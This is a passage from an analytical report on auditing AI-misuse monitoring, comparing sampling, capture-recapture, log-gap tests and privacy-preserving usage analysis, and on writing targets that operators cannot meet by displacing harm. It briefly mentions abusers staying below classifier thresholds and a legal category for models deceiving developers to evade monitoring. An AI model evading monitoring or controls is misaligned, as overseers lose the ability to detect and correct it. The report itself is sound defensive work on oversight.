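The provider will have to mark some entries "unknown", for example when a cloud company holds the logs. It also has to decide what counts as one use, since an agent that works for eight hours can do more damage than a chat app answering a single question.

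### Random samples of unreviewed use

Estimating the harm on an unmonitored deployment means looking at how people use it. The most direct way is to read a random sample of interactions, but serious misuse is rare, so a small sample will often contain none.

If the harm rate is p, the chance of finding no harms in n randomly chosen uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so a sample with no harms puts an upper bound of about 3/n on the harm rate at 95% confidence. Finding no harms in 3,000 uses rules out only rates above about 1,000 per million. Lowering the bound to 100 per million takes about 30,000 uses with no harms.

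B has 2 million uses and 100 harms per million uses. A sample of 3,000 uses would contain no harms about 74% of the time, and the operator could truthfully announce that its reviewers had found nothing. Finding no harms in that sample would also be compatible with 2,000 harms on B, ten times the real number.

Detecting a change takes an even larger sample. When the riskiest 2 million uses move to B, its harm rate triples from 100 to 300 per million. Samples of 30,000 before and after the move would typically contain about 3 and 9 harms, and a difference that large would occur about one time in seven even if the rate had stayed the same. Samples of 100,000 would contain about 10 and 30, a difference much harder to attribute to chance. When average uses move, B's rate doesn't change, so the auditor also needs the number of uses from the ledger to calculate that B's total harms have risen from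 200 to 700.

Reading 30,000 conversations at two minutes each takes 1,000 hours. Automated screening is far cheaper. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that their system could process 100,000 conversations for $48.81. But automated screening misses some kinds of harm, so people still need to read some of the conversations it labels harmless.

An auditor can also concentrate on the riskiest part of a surface. If newly opened accounts make up 5% of the use on B but half of its harms, their rate is 1,000 harms per million uses, and a sample of 3,000 of their uses would contain about three harms. That takes a tenth of the reading needed to find as many harms in a sample of all use on B, but it doesn't measure the rate among older accounts.

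Sampling single requests works badly for campaigns spread over many requests. A 1.5% sample of B's traffic would probably include four or five requests from a campaign of 300, but each might look harmless alone. Sampling whole accounts over several weeks works better, but the conversations must have been stored. Reviewers also miss some harms. If they recognise only 80%, a clean sample of 30,000 gives an upper bound of 125 per million instead of 100.

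### Comparing surfaces before and after a monitoring change

When a company changes its monitoring on one surface but not on another, an auditor can use difference-in-differences, the method Choi used for the Texas schools. Anthropic's June 2026 storage rule looks like a natural experiment of this kind, because it affected organisations with zero data retention but not people on consumer plans.

If the rule pushed misuse away from the newest models, some of it should have appeared on older Claude models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says eligible customers could keep using those models with zero retention. Suppose flags from these business customers on the older models rose from 800 to 1,000 a quarter, while flags from consumers on the same models rose 10%, from 4,000 to 4,400. Without the rule, the business customers' flags would presumably have risen 10% too, to 880. The additional 120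 flags are the estimate of displacement, and they correspond to 150 harms if 80% of harms are detected.

This calculation depends on four assumptions:

- **The two groups would have followed the same trend.** The auditor can check whether they did so in earlier quarters, but a bank's staff and the general public may well respond differently to a new model.
- **Detection stayed the same in both groups.** Stored conversations make campaigns easier to detect, so the auditor should use only flags from single requests, which Anthropic's classifiers screened throughout.
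- **The comparison group was unaffected.** If some abusers moved to consumer accounts, consumer flags would rise and the estimate would be too low.
- **Nothing else changed at the same time.**

The June rule badly violates the last assumption. It arrived on the same day as Claude Fable 5, so that model has no pre-rule period for comparison, and the launch may have drawn misuse away from older models. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the model on 12 June after an export-control order from the US government and did not restore it until 1 July. An auditor who compared the second quarter with the third would confuse the effects of the storage rule with those of the launch and the almost three-week shutdown.

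The September exemption is not a much cleaner test, because it came a day after Anthropic added Fable 5.1 to the models under the rule. Also, only eligible customers received it, for their own internal business applications, and they may have already differed from other customers.

A planned experiment would be more reliable. Anthropic said it would introduce its customer-held storage system in phases. If it used a lottery to choose which eligible customers went first, those still waiting would be a fair comparison group, as the untreated streets were in Bogotá. Even then, the auditor would need a measure of misuse that worked equally well before and after customers switched.

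### The displacement quotient for A and B

The weighted displacement quotient from policing compares the change in a neighbouring area with the change in the protected one. If harm on all other surfaces stays constant, the A and B example gives simple answers:

- When 5 million average uses move, harms on B rise by 500 and harms on A fall by 500. The quotient is 500 / −500 = −1, so displacement cancels the whole gain.
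- When the riskiest 2 million uses move, harms on B rise by 1,000 and harms on A again fall by 500. The quotient is −2, so the extra harm on B is twice the gain on A.

An operator who used flags instead of harms would get a quotient of zero in both cases, because B produces no flags. The calculation therefore needs an estimate of the harms on B, and the uncertainty in that estimate carries over to the quotient. Suppose the auditor samples 30,000 uses on B after the average uses have moved, and finds 3 harms. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 290 harms per million uses, or roughly 140 to 2,050 harms in 7 million uses. Even if the auditor knew every other figure exactly, the quotient could be anything from 0.1, which would suggest slight diffusion, to −3.7.

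A control surface is also hard to find. A criminologist can choose as a control a district too far away for most displaced burglars to reach. But someone banned from a chat app can open almost any other in a minute, so misuse may have spread to the surface the auditor chose as a control.

### Capture-recapture from two incident lists

Capture-recapture can estimate how many AI incidents are missing from both of two separate lists. Biologists use the method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

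Suppose a provider's internal list has 60 incidents, an external list has 40, and 8 incidents appear on both. The provider caught 8 of the 40 external incidents, or 20%. If it also caught 20% of all incidents, the total is 60 / 0.2 = 300. The two lists contain 92 different incidents, which would leave 208 on neither.

The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small. A common correction for small samples gives 277, with a 95% interval from about 140 to 420. Matching errors can also change the estimate a lot. If four more incidents were really the same events under different descriptions, the overlap would be 12 and the estimate would drop to 200.

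The method is good at detecting weaker monitoring. If the provider halves its coverage, it might record 30 incidents, 4 of which are among the 40 on the external list. The internal count has halved, but the estimated total is still 30 × 40 / 4 = 300.

The estimate fails when incidents move somewhere neither list covers. Suppose half of the 300 incidents move to downloaded models that run on private computers. The lists shrink to 30 and 20, with 4 in common, and the estimate becomes 30 × 20 / 4 = 150. The real total is still 300, but the estimate has fallen by half along with the count. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026), which combines several reporting systems, notes that an incident no system reports never enters the data. Statistical models can estimate how many incidents the systems missed by chance, but not how many happened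 where the systems could not record them.

The lists must also be independent, meaning that an incident on one is no more likely to appear on the other. Serious incidents tend to attract both journalists and internal investigators, which enlarges the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Two public databases have the same problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. Both rely largely on news reports, and probably on many of the same ones. The databases also define incidents slightly differently and sometimes combine related events into a single entry, so the overlap itself would be hard to count.

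With more than two lists, researchers can try to model how the lists depend on one another, but the estimate can vary with the model. Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, re-examined the estimate he had derived from six lists, published by the British government, that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery. He found that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, and that some other ways of choosing a model might select one of those.

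Correcting for missing cases can change how two groups compare. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) looked at ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded yearly rate was 0.57 per 100,000 for those deployed and 0.38 for the others. Correction raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44, which increased the ratio between them from 1.5 to about 1.7. Similarly, two AI surfaces with equal recorded incident rates could have very different real rates if incidents on one are more likely to go unreported.

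### Measures from outside the provider

An auditor can count victims instead of relying on the provider's monitoring. Fraud victims can report their losses whether the fraudster used a chat app, a reseller or a downloaded model. If reported losses stay level while a provider's count halves, the auditor has reason to look for displacement, much as satellite readings gave reason to doubt the air monitors.

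One provider's safeguards may change the number of victim reports too little to detect. Suppose police receive 20,000 reports of a type of fraud each quarter, give or take 1,000, and the provider's safeguards prevent 200 cases. Analysts couldn't see that reduction in the total, or tell whether the 200 cases reappeared elsewhere. Victims also rarely know whether a fraudster used a model, or which one. Victim reports are therefore most useful for harms in which AI has a large role and a change affects much of the market, such as abusive synthetic images after several image services tighten their filters at once.

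For images, takedown data are another possible source of evidence. Hotlines and hosting companies can count the synthetic images they remove and, when the files contain enough traces, identify the type of model that made them. These counts depend on how hard people search, as the CyberTipline totals did, so a hotline that hires more analysts will remove more images even if nobody makes more of them.

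Incident databases have broader coverage but omit incidents that journalists don't report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) used 1,901 AI incidents to check which risks companies had disclosed in filings with the US securities regulator. It warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI was outside the sample because it did not file with the regulator, but it was linked to more incidents than any company that did file, except Alphabet. That could reflect its safety, its large number of users or its press coverage. The study also assigned each incident to the company that provided or deployed the AI system, not to the developer of a model inside it. Counting the developers of components did not change the study's results, but an auditor who tracks misuse from one model to another needs to know which model was involved.

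These databases can also grow because people put more effort into reporting. Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database has a leaderboard to encourage submissions. An energetic volunteer could raise the count even in a quarter when harm fell.

For open-weight models, the most accessible figure is the number of downloads. Casper and colleagues explain that these models are often modified and redistributed many times, which makes their spread and use hard to track. One download may serve a single student or a business with a million customers, and a cloud server may download the same file every time it restarts. A sudden jump in downloads of a model with its safeguards removed, just after a closed service tightens its rules, would suggest displacement. To estimate use, researchers would need survey-like evidence or data from cloud computing providers.

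### Bunching and gaps in the logs

Some signs of manipulation are visible in the provider's own records. Suppose a provider must fix every known fault within 90 days. It closes 20 faults in the twelfth week after discovery, 65 in the thirteenth, just before the limit, and 4 in the fourteenth. The calculation used for the New Zealand hospitals, applied to numbers of faults instead of percentages, gives a spike of 65 − (20 + 4)/2 = 53. As in the hospitals, an honest rush to finish on time would produce the same spike, so the auditor should test some of the 65 faults to see whether engineers fixed or just relabelled them.

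Classifier scores can bunch too. If a classifier flags anything that scores 0.80 or more, an unusual number of conversations at 0.78 or 0.79 might mean that abusers have learned to stay just below the threshold, or that staff have adjusted scores by hand. An operator could also reduce flags by raising the threshold to 0.90, which would not cause bunching. An auditor would find that change by applying the old threshold to the new scores and comparing the number of flags.

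Bunching near a target is only visible across several totals. One quarterly total of 398 flags against a target of 400 proves little, but 30 teams all finishing between 390 and 400 would deserve a closer look.

An auditor can examine gaps in logs with the test that Mu and colleagues used on air monitors. The auditor lists times when misuse was likely to be high, such as the two days after somebody published a new way around a model's safeguards, and checks whether the company logged a smaller share of traffic then than on randomly chosen dates.

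Even short gaps in logging can hide a large share of harm. If logs are missing for 2% of uses, and the harm rate in those uses is ten times the rate elsewhere, the missing 2% contains about 17% of all harm. The gaps may have an innocent cause, because a new jailbreak or a popular launch can overload the logging system. The auditor should therefore also check whether logs are missing from equally busy periods when nobody expected extra misuse. Neither test can find harm that has moved to a surface without logs.

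### What privacy-preserving usage analysis can add

Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. A model summarises a sample of conversations and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters and discards those with too few conversations or accounts. A model then describes each remaining cluster, and another check removes descriptions that contain private information.

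Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics were known in advance, and it sorted 94% of them into the right categories. Clio also helped uncover misuse by grouping requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and banned them.

This could help identify displacement in two ways. It can expose a fall in detection, because it found kinds of misuse that the classifiers missed. It can also show whether the mix of uses on a surface changed. If requests for a certain kind of fraud vanish from surface A in the week after a crackdown and appear on surface B, the auditor can infer that they probably moved.

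But the deployments where this would be most useful are often missing from the data. The published Clio results cover only consumer conversations. For safety investigations, Anthropic also analysed some traffic from its own API, but excluded certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. Clio looks only at Claude, so someone who splits a harmful task between Claude and a rival model might escape notice. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and is no use for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

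In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers use the tool for the first time. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. METR's sample covered the weeks before and after a model release, the sort of comparison a study of displacement would need. The pilot again left out Team, Enterprise and API customers.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns researchers not to treat the clusters as measurements of how common a harm is. The instructions to the model favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, so a cluster's label can sound worse than most of the conversations in it. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters, so a drop from 900 to 700 conversations in a cluster of fraud requests may not reflect any change in fraud. The company recommends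 using a classifier with fixed categories to estimate how common something is.

Outside researchers receive only the totals, which makes errors hard to catch. Anthropic had the three groups first test their questions on public conversations they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. The company also withheld or edited clusters that described how users got around its safeguards. These were less than 5% of the clusters in each study, but an auditor studying displacement would particularly want to see them.

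In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that summaries can still leak personal details when they are protected by layers of informal safeguards rather than by a mathematical guarantee. Anthropic had hired privacy researchers at Imperial College London to examine the pilot's data, and the researchers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues argue that this audit assumed too weak an attacker.

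In response to the audit, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster. That should make the published data safer, but it will hide more of the small groups where displaced misuse might first appear. When Anthropic uses the tool to enforce its own rules, it drops the size limits and can trace results back to accounts. That version is much better at finding abusers, but it lacks the protections that make the research version suitable for outsiders.

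### The privacy objection to wider monitoring

Most of these methods work better when monitors can see more conversations, but there are good reasons not to allow this. People ask AI models about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Companies use them to get legal advice and to work on unpublished results and drug safety reports. If these conversations are stored, thieves could steal them and courts could demand them. A monitoring tool built to find fraud could also later be used to find political dissidents.

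Strict monitoring can cause displacement if it drives customers to a less monitored service. If a hospital switches to a downloaded model to protect its patients' records, the developer's monitoring no longer covers the hospital's use, and the patients' care may rely on a less capable model.

One reply is that software can look for misuse without showing conversations to the provider's staff, as the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2026 are designed to do. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption and isolated hardware can improve both safety and privacy and offer guarantees that outsiders can audit. He also lists unsolved problems, including how customers appeal and what happens when the provider updates the software. When OpenAI previewed its system in August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep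 zero data retention* noted that the technical details were not yet public.

These systems resolve much of the objection, but they were built to catch misuse rather than measure how much occurs. Anthropic says its scans look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or signs of stolen credentials. Missed cases produce no alert, so someone still has to read a sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how many the software misses.

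The customer could do the reading. Banks and hospitals already employ people with permission to see their confidential records. These people could read a random sample of conversations and report only how many they read and how many harms they found. For B, a sample of 30,000 is 1.5% of the traffic, which is a much smaller intrusion than having a provider's staff read all of it. A customer may not want to report misuse by its own employees, so an auditor could add some artificial cases to the sample and check whether the customer reports them.

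For most business use, customer-run sampling seems a reasonable compromise. It won't work for people who run downloaded models at home. For them, counting victims is better, though less precise.

### Which method catches which route

In this table, "yes" means the method can reveal the change if the data are good enough. The fourth column covers the provider's other surfaces, including those it normally leaves unreviewed.

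| Method | Coverage or detection falls | Counting rule narrows | Harm moves to the provider's other surfaces | Harm moves to rival or downloaded models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage ledger | Yes, if someone retests detection | Yes, if it lists flags before and after the rule | Shows that use moved, not harm | No |
| Random sampling | Yes | Yes | Yes, with large samples and usage figures | No |
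| Before-and-after comparison | No, it assumes steady detection | No, it assumes a steady rule | Yes, with a suitable comparison group | Only if other companies share data |
| Displacement quotient | No | No | Yes, using estimated harms | Only with outside estimates of harm |
| Capture-recapture | Yes, if the lists are independent | Yes, if the internal list follows the rule | Only if the lists reach those surfaces | Only if the lists reach those models |
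| Victim reports and other outside measures | Only if the effect is large | Only if the effect is large | Only if the effect is large | Only if the effect is large |
| Bunching and log-gap tests | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Privacy-preserving usage analysis | Can reveal missed kinds of misuse | No | Can reveal a changed mix, where it has access | No |

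## How to write a target that moved harm does not satisfy

An operator can meet a target of 400 flags by moving use to surface B, because the target limits only the number of flags. Extra conditions can prevent this. Regulators and researchers have tried or proposed most of the conditions below in other fields, and each has a drawback.

### A minimum coverage

The simplest addition is a coverage floor, a minimum share of use that monitoring must examine. If coverage drops below the floor, the operator misses the target whatever the count. In the A and B example, the operator starts by examining 10 million of 12 million uses, or 83%. Suppose the target becomes "no more than 400 flags, with at least 80% of all use examined". Halving A's coverage or moving 5 million average uses to B would leave 42% of use examined, and moving the riskiest 2 million to B would leave 67%, so the operator would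 miss the target in all three cases.

The floor can also fail an operator that has reduced harm. If half of A's use stops and nothing replaces it, harm goes down, but coverage falls to 71% because B now makes up more of the total. The floor also doesn't guard against a classifier that detects less or a counting rule that admits fewer flags, since neither changes the share of use examined.

The limit on how many days US outdoor air monitors can miss is a floor of this kind. Its weakness, as the gaps at the Jersey City monitor suggest, is that the operator can choose which days to miss.

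### Missing data counted as bad data

The US Acid Rain Program treats gaps more harshly. It limits sulphur dioxide from power stations by making each plant hold one tradeable allowance for every ton it emits. Most plants measure their emissions continuously, and when a monitor fails, the plant must fill in every missing hour with a substitute value. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, the online text of the federal rule, makes that value higher for monitors that miss more hours:

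| Share of hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours just before and after | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
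| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could potentially emit | The same |

In the bottom two rows, a plant can use a lower value if it shows that its pollution-control equipment kept working during the gap.

Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, EPA staff who worked on the programme, explain in *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* (2006) that the high values make a plant overreport its emissions, which gives it a strong reason to maintain its monitors. Every extra ton reported uses up an allowance, and a plant without enough allowances pays an automatic penalty. In 2004 the owners of four units paid about $1.4 million for exceeding their allowances by 465 tons. Allowances for those tons would have cost $139,500.

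EPA (2021) found that plants had valid measurements for 99.4% of operating hours between 2015 and 2019, so few hours needed filling. The rule may explain this high figure, but so may the equipment tests and audits that the same plants face. The rule still discourages gaps, unlike outdoor monitoring, where a gap on a high-pollution day improves the result. Other emissions trading programmes have since adopted the same monitoring regulations, according to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025).

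The rule is lenient about short gaps. A plant that runs all year can leave 5% of its hours, or 438, unmonitored and still be in the top row of the table. If it switched off its monitor for a few unusually dirty hours at a time, it could report readings from the cleaner hours on either side instead.

An AI target could apply the same idea by assuming a high harm rate for unexamined use. At 500 harms per million uses, surface B would start with 1,000 assumed harms instead of no flags, and every million uses moved there would add another 500. The rate would be hard to choose. Engineers can use the sulphur content of a plant's fuel to estimate the most sulphur dioxide it could emit, but there is no comparable way to estimate the most harm a million conversations could do.

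### Checks that nobody can predict

Bevan and Hood, who documented the gaming of English hospital targets, argue that completely specifying a target and how it is measured almost invites managers to game it. They propose publishing how the checks work and, afterwards, the results, but not exactly when or where the checks will happen. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on or what speed sets them off.

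Bevan and Hood give the example of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. An official inquiry recommended statistical monitoring of deaths in doctors' practices, and a test on old records suggested that this would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood doubt that it would have worked at the time. If Shipman had known the threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it, while many innocent doctors came under suspicion.

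Suppose an AI operator relaxes its monitoring in 6 of the 13 weeks in a quarter. An auditor who announces which week will be checked will never catch it. Checking one random week without notice gives a 46% chance of catching it, and checking two gives a 73% chance. The Inspector General recommended that the EPA stop publishing its air-sampling dates for the same reason.

Schakenbach and colleagues warn that auditors who arrive unannounced may find the plant shut down. An AI auditor could similarly draw a week when the model was offline, and would then need to draw another week.

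### Weights for severity

A target can limit the total weight of harms instead of their number, with serious harms weighted most, much as the squared-gap index gives the poorest people the most weight. In the earlier example of an AI company with 100 known faults, a target for the number of open faults favoured fixing the minor ones. A target of cutting the total weight from 480 to 320 would require the team to fix serious faults, because fixing all the minor ones only brings the total down to 400.

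The result depends on the weights. A serious fault in that example takes ten times as long to fix as a minor one, so a weight above 10 favours fixing serious faults and a weight below 10 favours fixing minor ones. A manager who wants an easy quarter could argue that serious faults deserve a weight of 5 instead of 20. Someone outside the team should set the weights before the quarter begins, though they will still be partly a matter of judgement.

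### A second measure that somebody else holds

English hospitals faced many inspectors but no systematic audit of their data, a gap Bevan and Hood call the "audit hole". They suspect this gap suited ministers, who could report better figures without asking how real they were. To fill it, they recommend an independent office for performance data, an idea they take from the American scholar Robert Behn.

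Bevan and Hood also want people to visit hospitals at random. Staff often know about problems that the statistics miss, and research on nursing homes in the US and Australia found that inspectors rarely left without a useful tip-off from an employee. Bevan and Hood expect these measures to reduce gaming but not eliminate it.

In the Acid Rain Program, plants measure their own emissions and pay for their own equipment tests, which is a conflict of interest. They must tell the EPA when tests will happen so that it can send observers, and a named representative must certify the data under threat of a fine or prison. Schakenbach and colleagues also describe data-checking software that the EPA does not share. One tool flags plants whose fuel use doesn't match their electricity output, which may mean the data are wrong.

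The second measure also has to include the people the target leaves out. A survey of new patients alone would not have found the harm at the eye clinic, where returning patients lost their sight.

### "Halve flagged misuse", rewritten

The original target asks the operator to reduce its flags from 800 to 400. A stronger version would ask it to reduce estimated harm on A and B together from 1,200 to no more than 700 a quarter. That is the total if A's harm rate halves, so the new target demands no more real improvement than management presumably wanted in the first place. It has five conditions:

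1. The operator estimates harms on A by taking all flags, before any counting rule, and dividing by coverage and the detection rate.
2. An outside auditor measures the detection rate every quarter by hiding known cases in the traffic, on dates that the operator doesn't know.
3. Customers on B review a random sample of 100,000 uses, including some artificial cases that the auditor has added. If they don't, every million uses on B count as 500 harms.
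4. The target fails if monitoring examines less than 95% of use on A.
5. The auditor sets severity weights before the quarter starts. In the example, every harm has a weight of 1.

If the estimates are accurate, the seven changes that each produced 400 flags now give different results:

| What changes | Flags | Estimated harm | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's harm rate halves | 400 | 700 | Met |
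| Half of A's use stops and nothing replaces it | 400 | 700 | Met |
| Reviewers examine only half of A's use | 400 | 1,200 | Missed |
| Detection on A falls from 80% to 40% | 400 | 1,200 | Missed |
| The counting rule admits half of A's flags | 400 | 1,200 | Missed |
| 5 million average uses move from A to B | 400 | 1,200 | Missed |
| The riskiest 2 million uses move to B, where their harm rate doubles | 400 | 1,700 | Missed |

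The operator cannot meet the new target by weakening monitoring, narrowing the counting rule or letting the use move to B. It can still meet the target if the use moves to a rival's service or a downloaded model. To the operator, that looks the same as the second row, in which the use stops.

The result for B will also be uncertain. A sample of 100,000 uses would typically contain about 10 harms, and the real total on B could plausibly be from about 100 to 370. An operator whose result was close to 700 could pass or fail by luck. At two minutes per conversation, reading the sample would take more than 3,300 hours each quarter, which is roughly the work of seven full-time reviewers.

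### What the law counts as an incident

A regulator could base a target on incidents that companies must report by law, but the legal definitions are themselves counting rules, and some are very narrow. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

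- Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm. This means a risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.
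- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Most of the misuse that AI companies flag falls outside this definition. If all 1,200 harms in the A and B example were ordinary frauds, every row of the table would show zero critical safety incidents. Stolen weights don't count until somebody is hurt, unless the theft falls under another category. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites 80 incidents as signs of a "loss of control", but under SB 53 a loss of control counts in its own right only if it kills or injures someone.

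The law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It covers internal use, which many public counts leave out. But a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a developer that monitors less may discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold for harm. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, summarise its Article 73 as requiring reports of serious incidents involving death, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or violations of fundamental rights. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure also counts. One victim can be enough to require a report, but the Article covers only high-risk AI systems, which exclude most everyday use of a chat app.

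A separate part of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. That duty has applied since August 2025, earlier than the duties for high-risk systems. The voluntary code of practice for these models also lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, as reportable. An intrusion could therefore be included in a European count but not in California's.

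### What public incident records can show

Mumtaz and colleagues tried to find out whether companies comply with such laws. They started with 1,365 cases in the AI Incident Database, narrowed them to 480 from 2020 to 2026, and searched the reports for signs of compliance with the AI Act and two other frameworks. In 77.1% of the cases, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the Act requires once a high-risk system is in use.

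They also report that compliance with the Act's monitoring requirement differed greatly depending on who found the incident. Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the incidents, and 87.5% of those showed full or partial compliance, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that journalists, users, regulators or other outsiders found.

Much of this gap may come from the method. Mumtaz and colleagues judged compliance partly by how an incident came to light and by keywords about monitoring, so an incident that a company's own monitoring detected was likely to count as evidence of monitoring almost by definition. They acknowledge two other problems: firms with good monitoring may be better run in general, and incidents resolved internally often never reach the database.

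The absence of any mention of monitoring in public reports is also weak evidence that a company broke the rules. A reporter covering a wrongful arrest has little reason to describe the software company's monitoring. Suppose companies were monitoring their systems properly in 60% of incidents, but reports mentioned it in only a tenth of those cases. Then 94% of incidents would show no evidence of monitoring, even though the company was monitoring properly in more than half of them.

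California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so a developer could report every incident on time without leaving a public trace. The state will publish yearly summaries from 2027, but they will be anonymised and combined. Many of the 480 incidents also happened before the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, when companies had no duty under it.

The study is still useful for showing how little outsiders can learn about monitoring from public reports. It provides little evidence about misuse because Mumtaz and colleagues excluded malicious use, scams and impersonation.

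### Cost and blurred responsibility

One objection to broader targets is that they are harder to check. Checking the rewritten target requires an auditor, thousands of hours of reading and the cooperation of customers, whereas checking the original requires only a log the operator already keeps.

The Acid Rain Program reduced its costs by spending less on small sources. Schakenbach and colleagues explain that some low-emitting oil and gas units can use deliberately high default values in place of continuous monitors. The EPA set the limits so that eligible units produced less than 1% of emissions. Large coal-fired plants face the strictest tests. An AI operator could likewise apply the default rate to its smallest deployments and spend its reviewers' time on the large ones. This works only if somebody tracks the combined size of the small deployments, because an operator could split one large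 deployment into fifty small ones.

The other part of the objection is that a target covering several surfaces lets everyone blame someone else. The team that runs surface A can do excellent work and still miss the target because the sales department moved a customer to B. The operator can avoid this by judging A's team on A's harm rate and making the executive who decides which customers go where responsible for the total. With outside companies, it helps to agree in advance on who does what. Lemieux and Abouzeid divide the work of preventing AI incidents among developers, evaluation partners, operators and platforms, and separate this division from blame and legal liability. Under such a division, a cloud company can agree to check logs without admitting fault for what a customer does.

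### Use that the provider cannot see

Providers can also object that it is unfair to judge them on use they can't see. The objection is largely right for rival services and for weights already downloaded. The provider can't measure or stop that harm, so meeting a target that included it would depend mostly on other people's decisions. Outside estimates of this harm, like a coverage ledger, are still worth publishing beside the result, but whether the provider passes shouldn't depend on them.

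The objection is much weaker for deployments that the provider sets up itself. A power station with a broken emissions monitor must still report a figure, because it is responsible for maintaining the monitor. Likewise, an AI provider that agrees to a private deployment for a bank chooses to give up its ability to monitor that use, and it can ask the bank, as part of the contract, to review a sample.

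A high default rate could still do damage if the provider has no practical way to replace it with a measurement. If the default is 500 harms per million uses, a hospital whose real rate is 100 would count as five times as harmful as it is. The provider might turn the hospital away, and the hospital might run a downloaded model instead. The hospital should therefore have time to set up its own review before the default applies.
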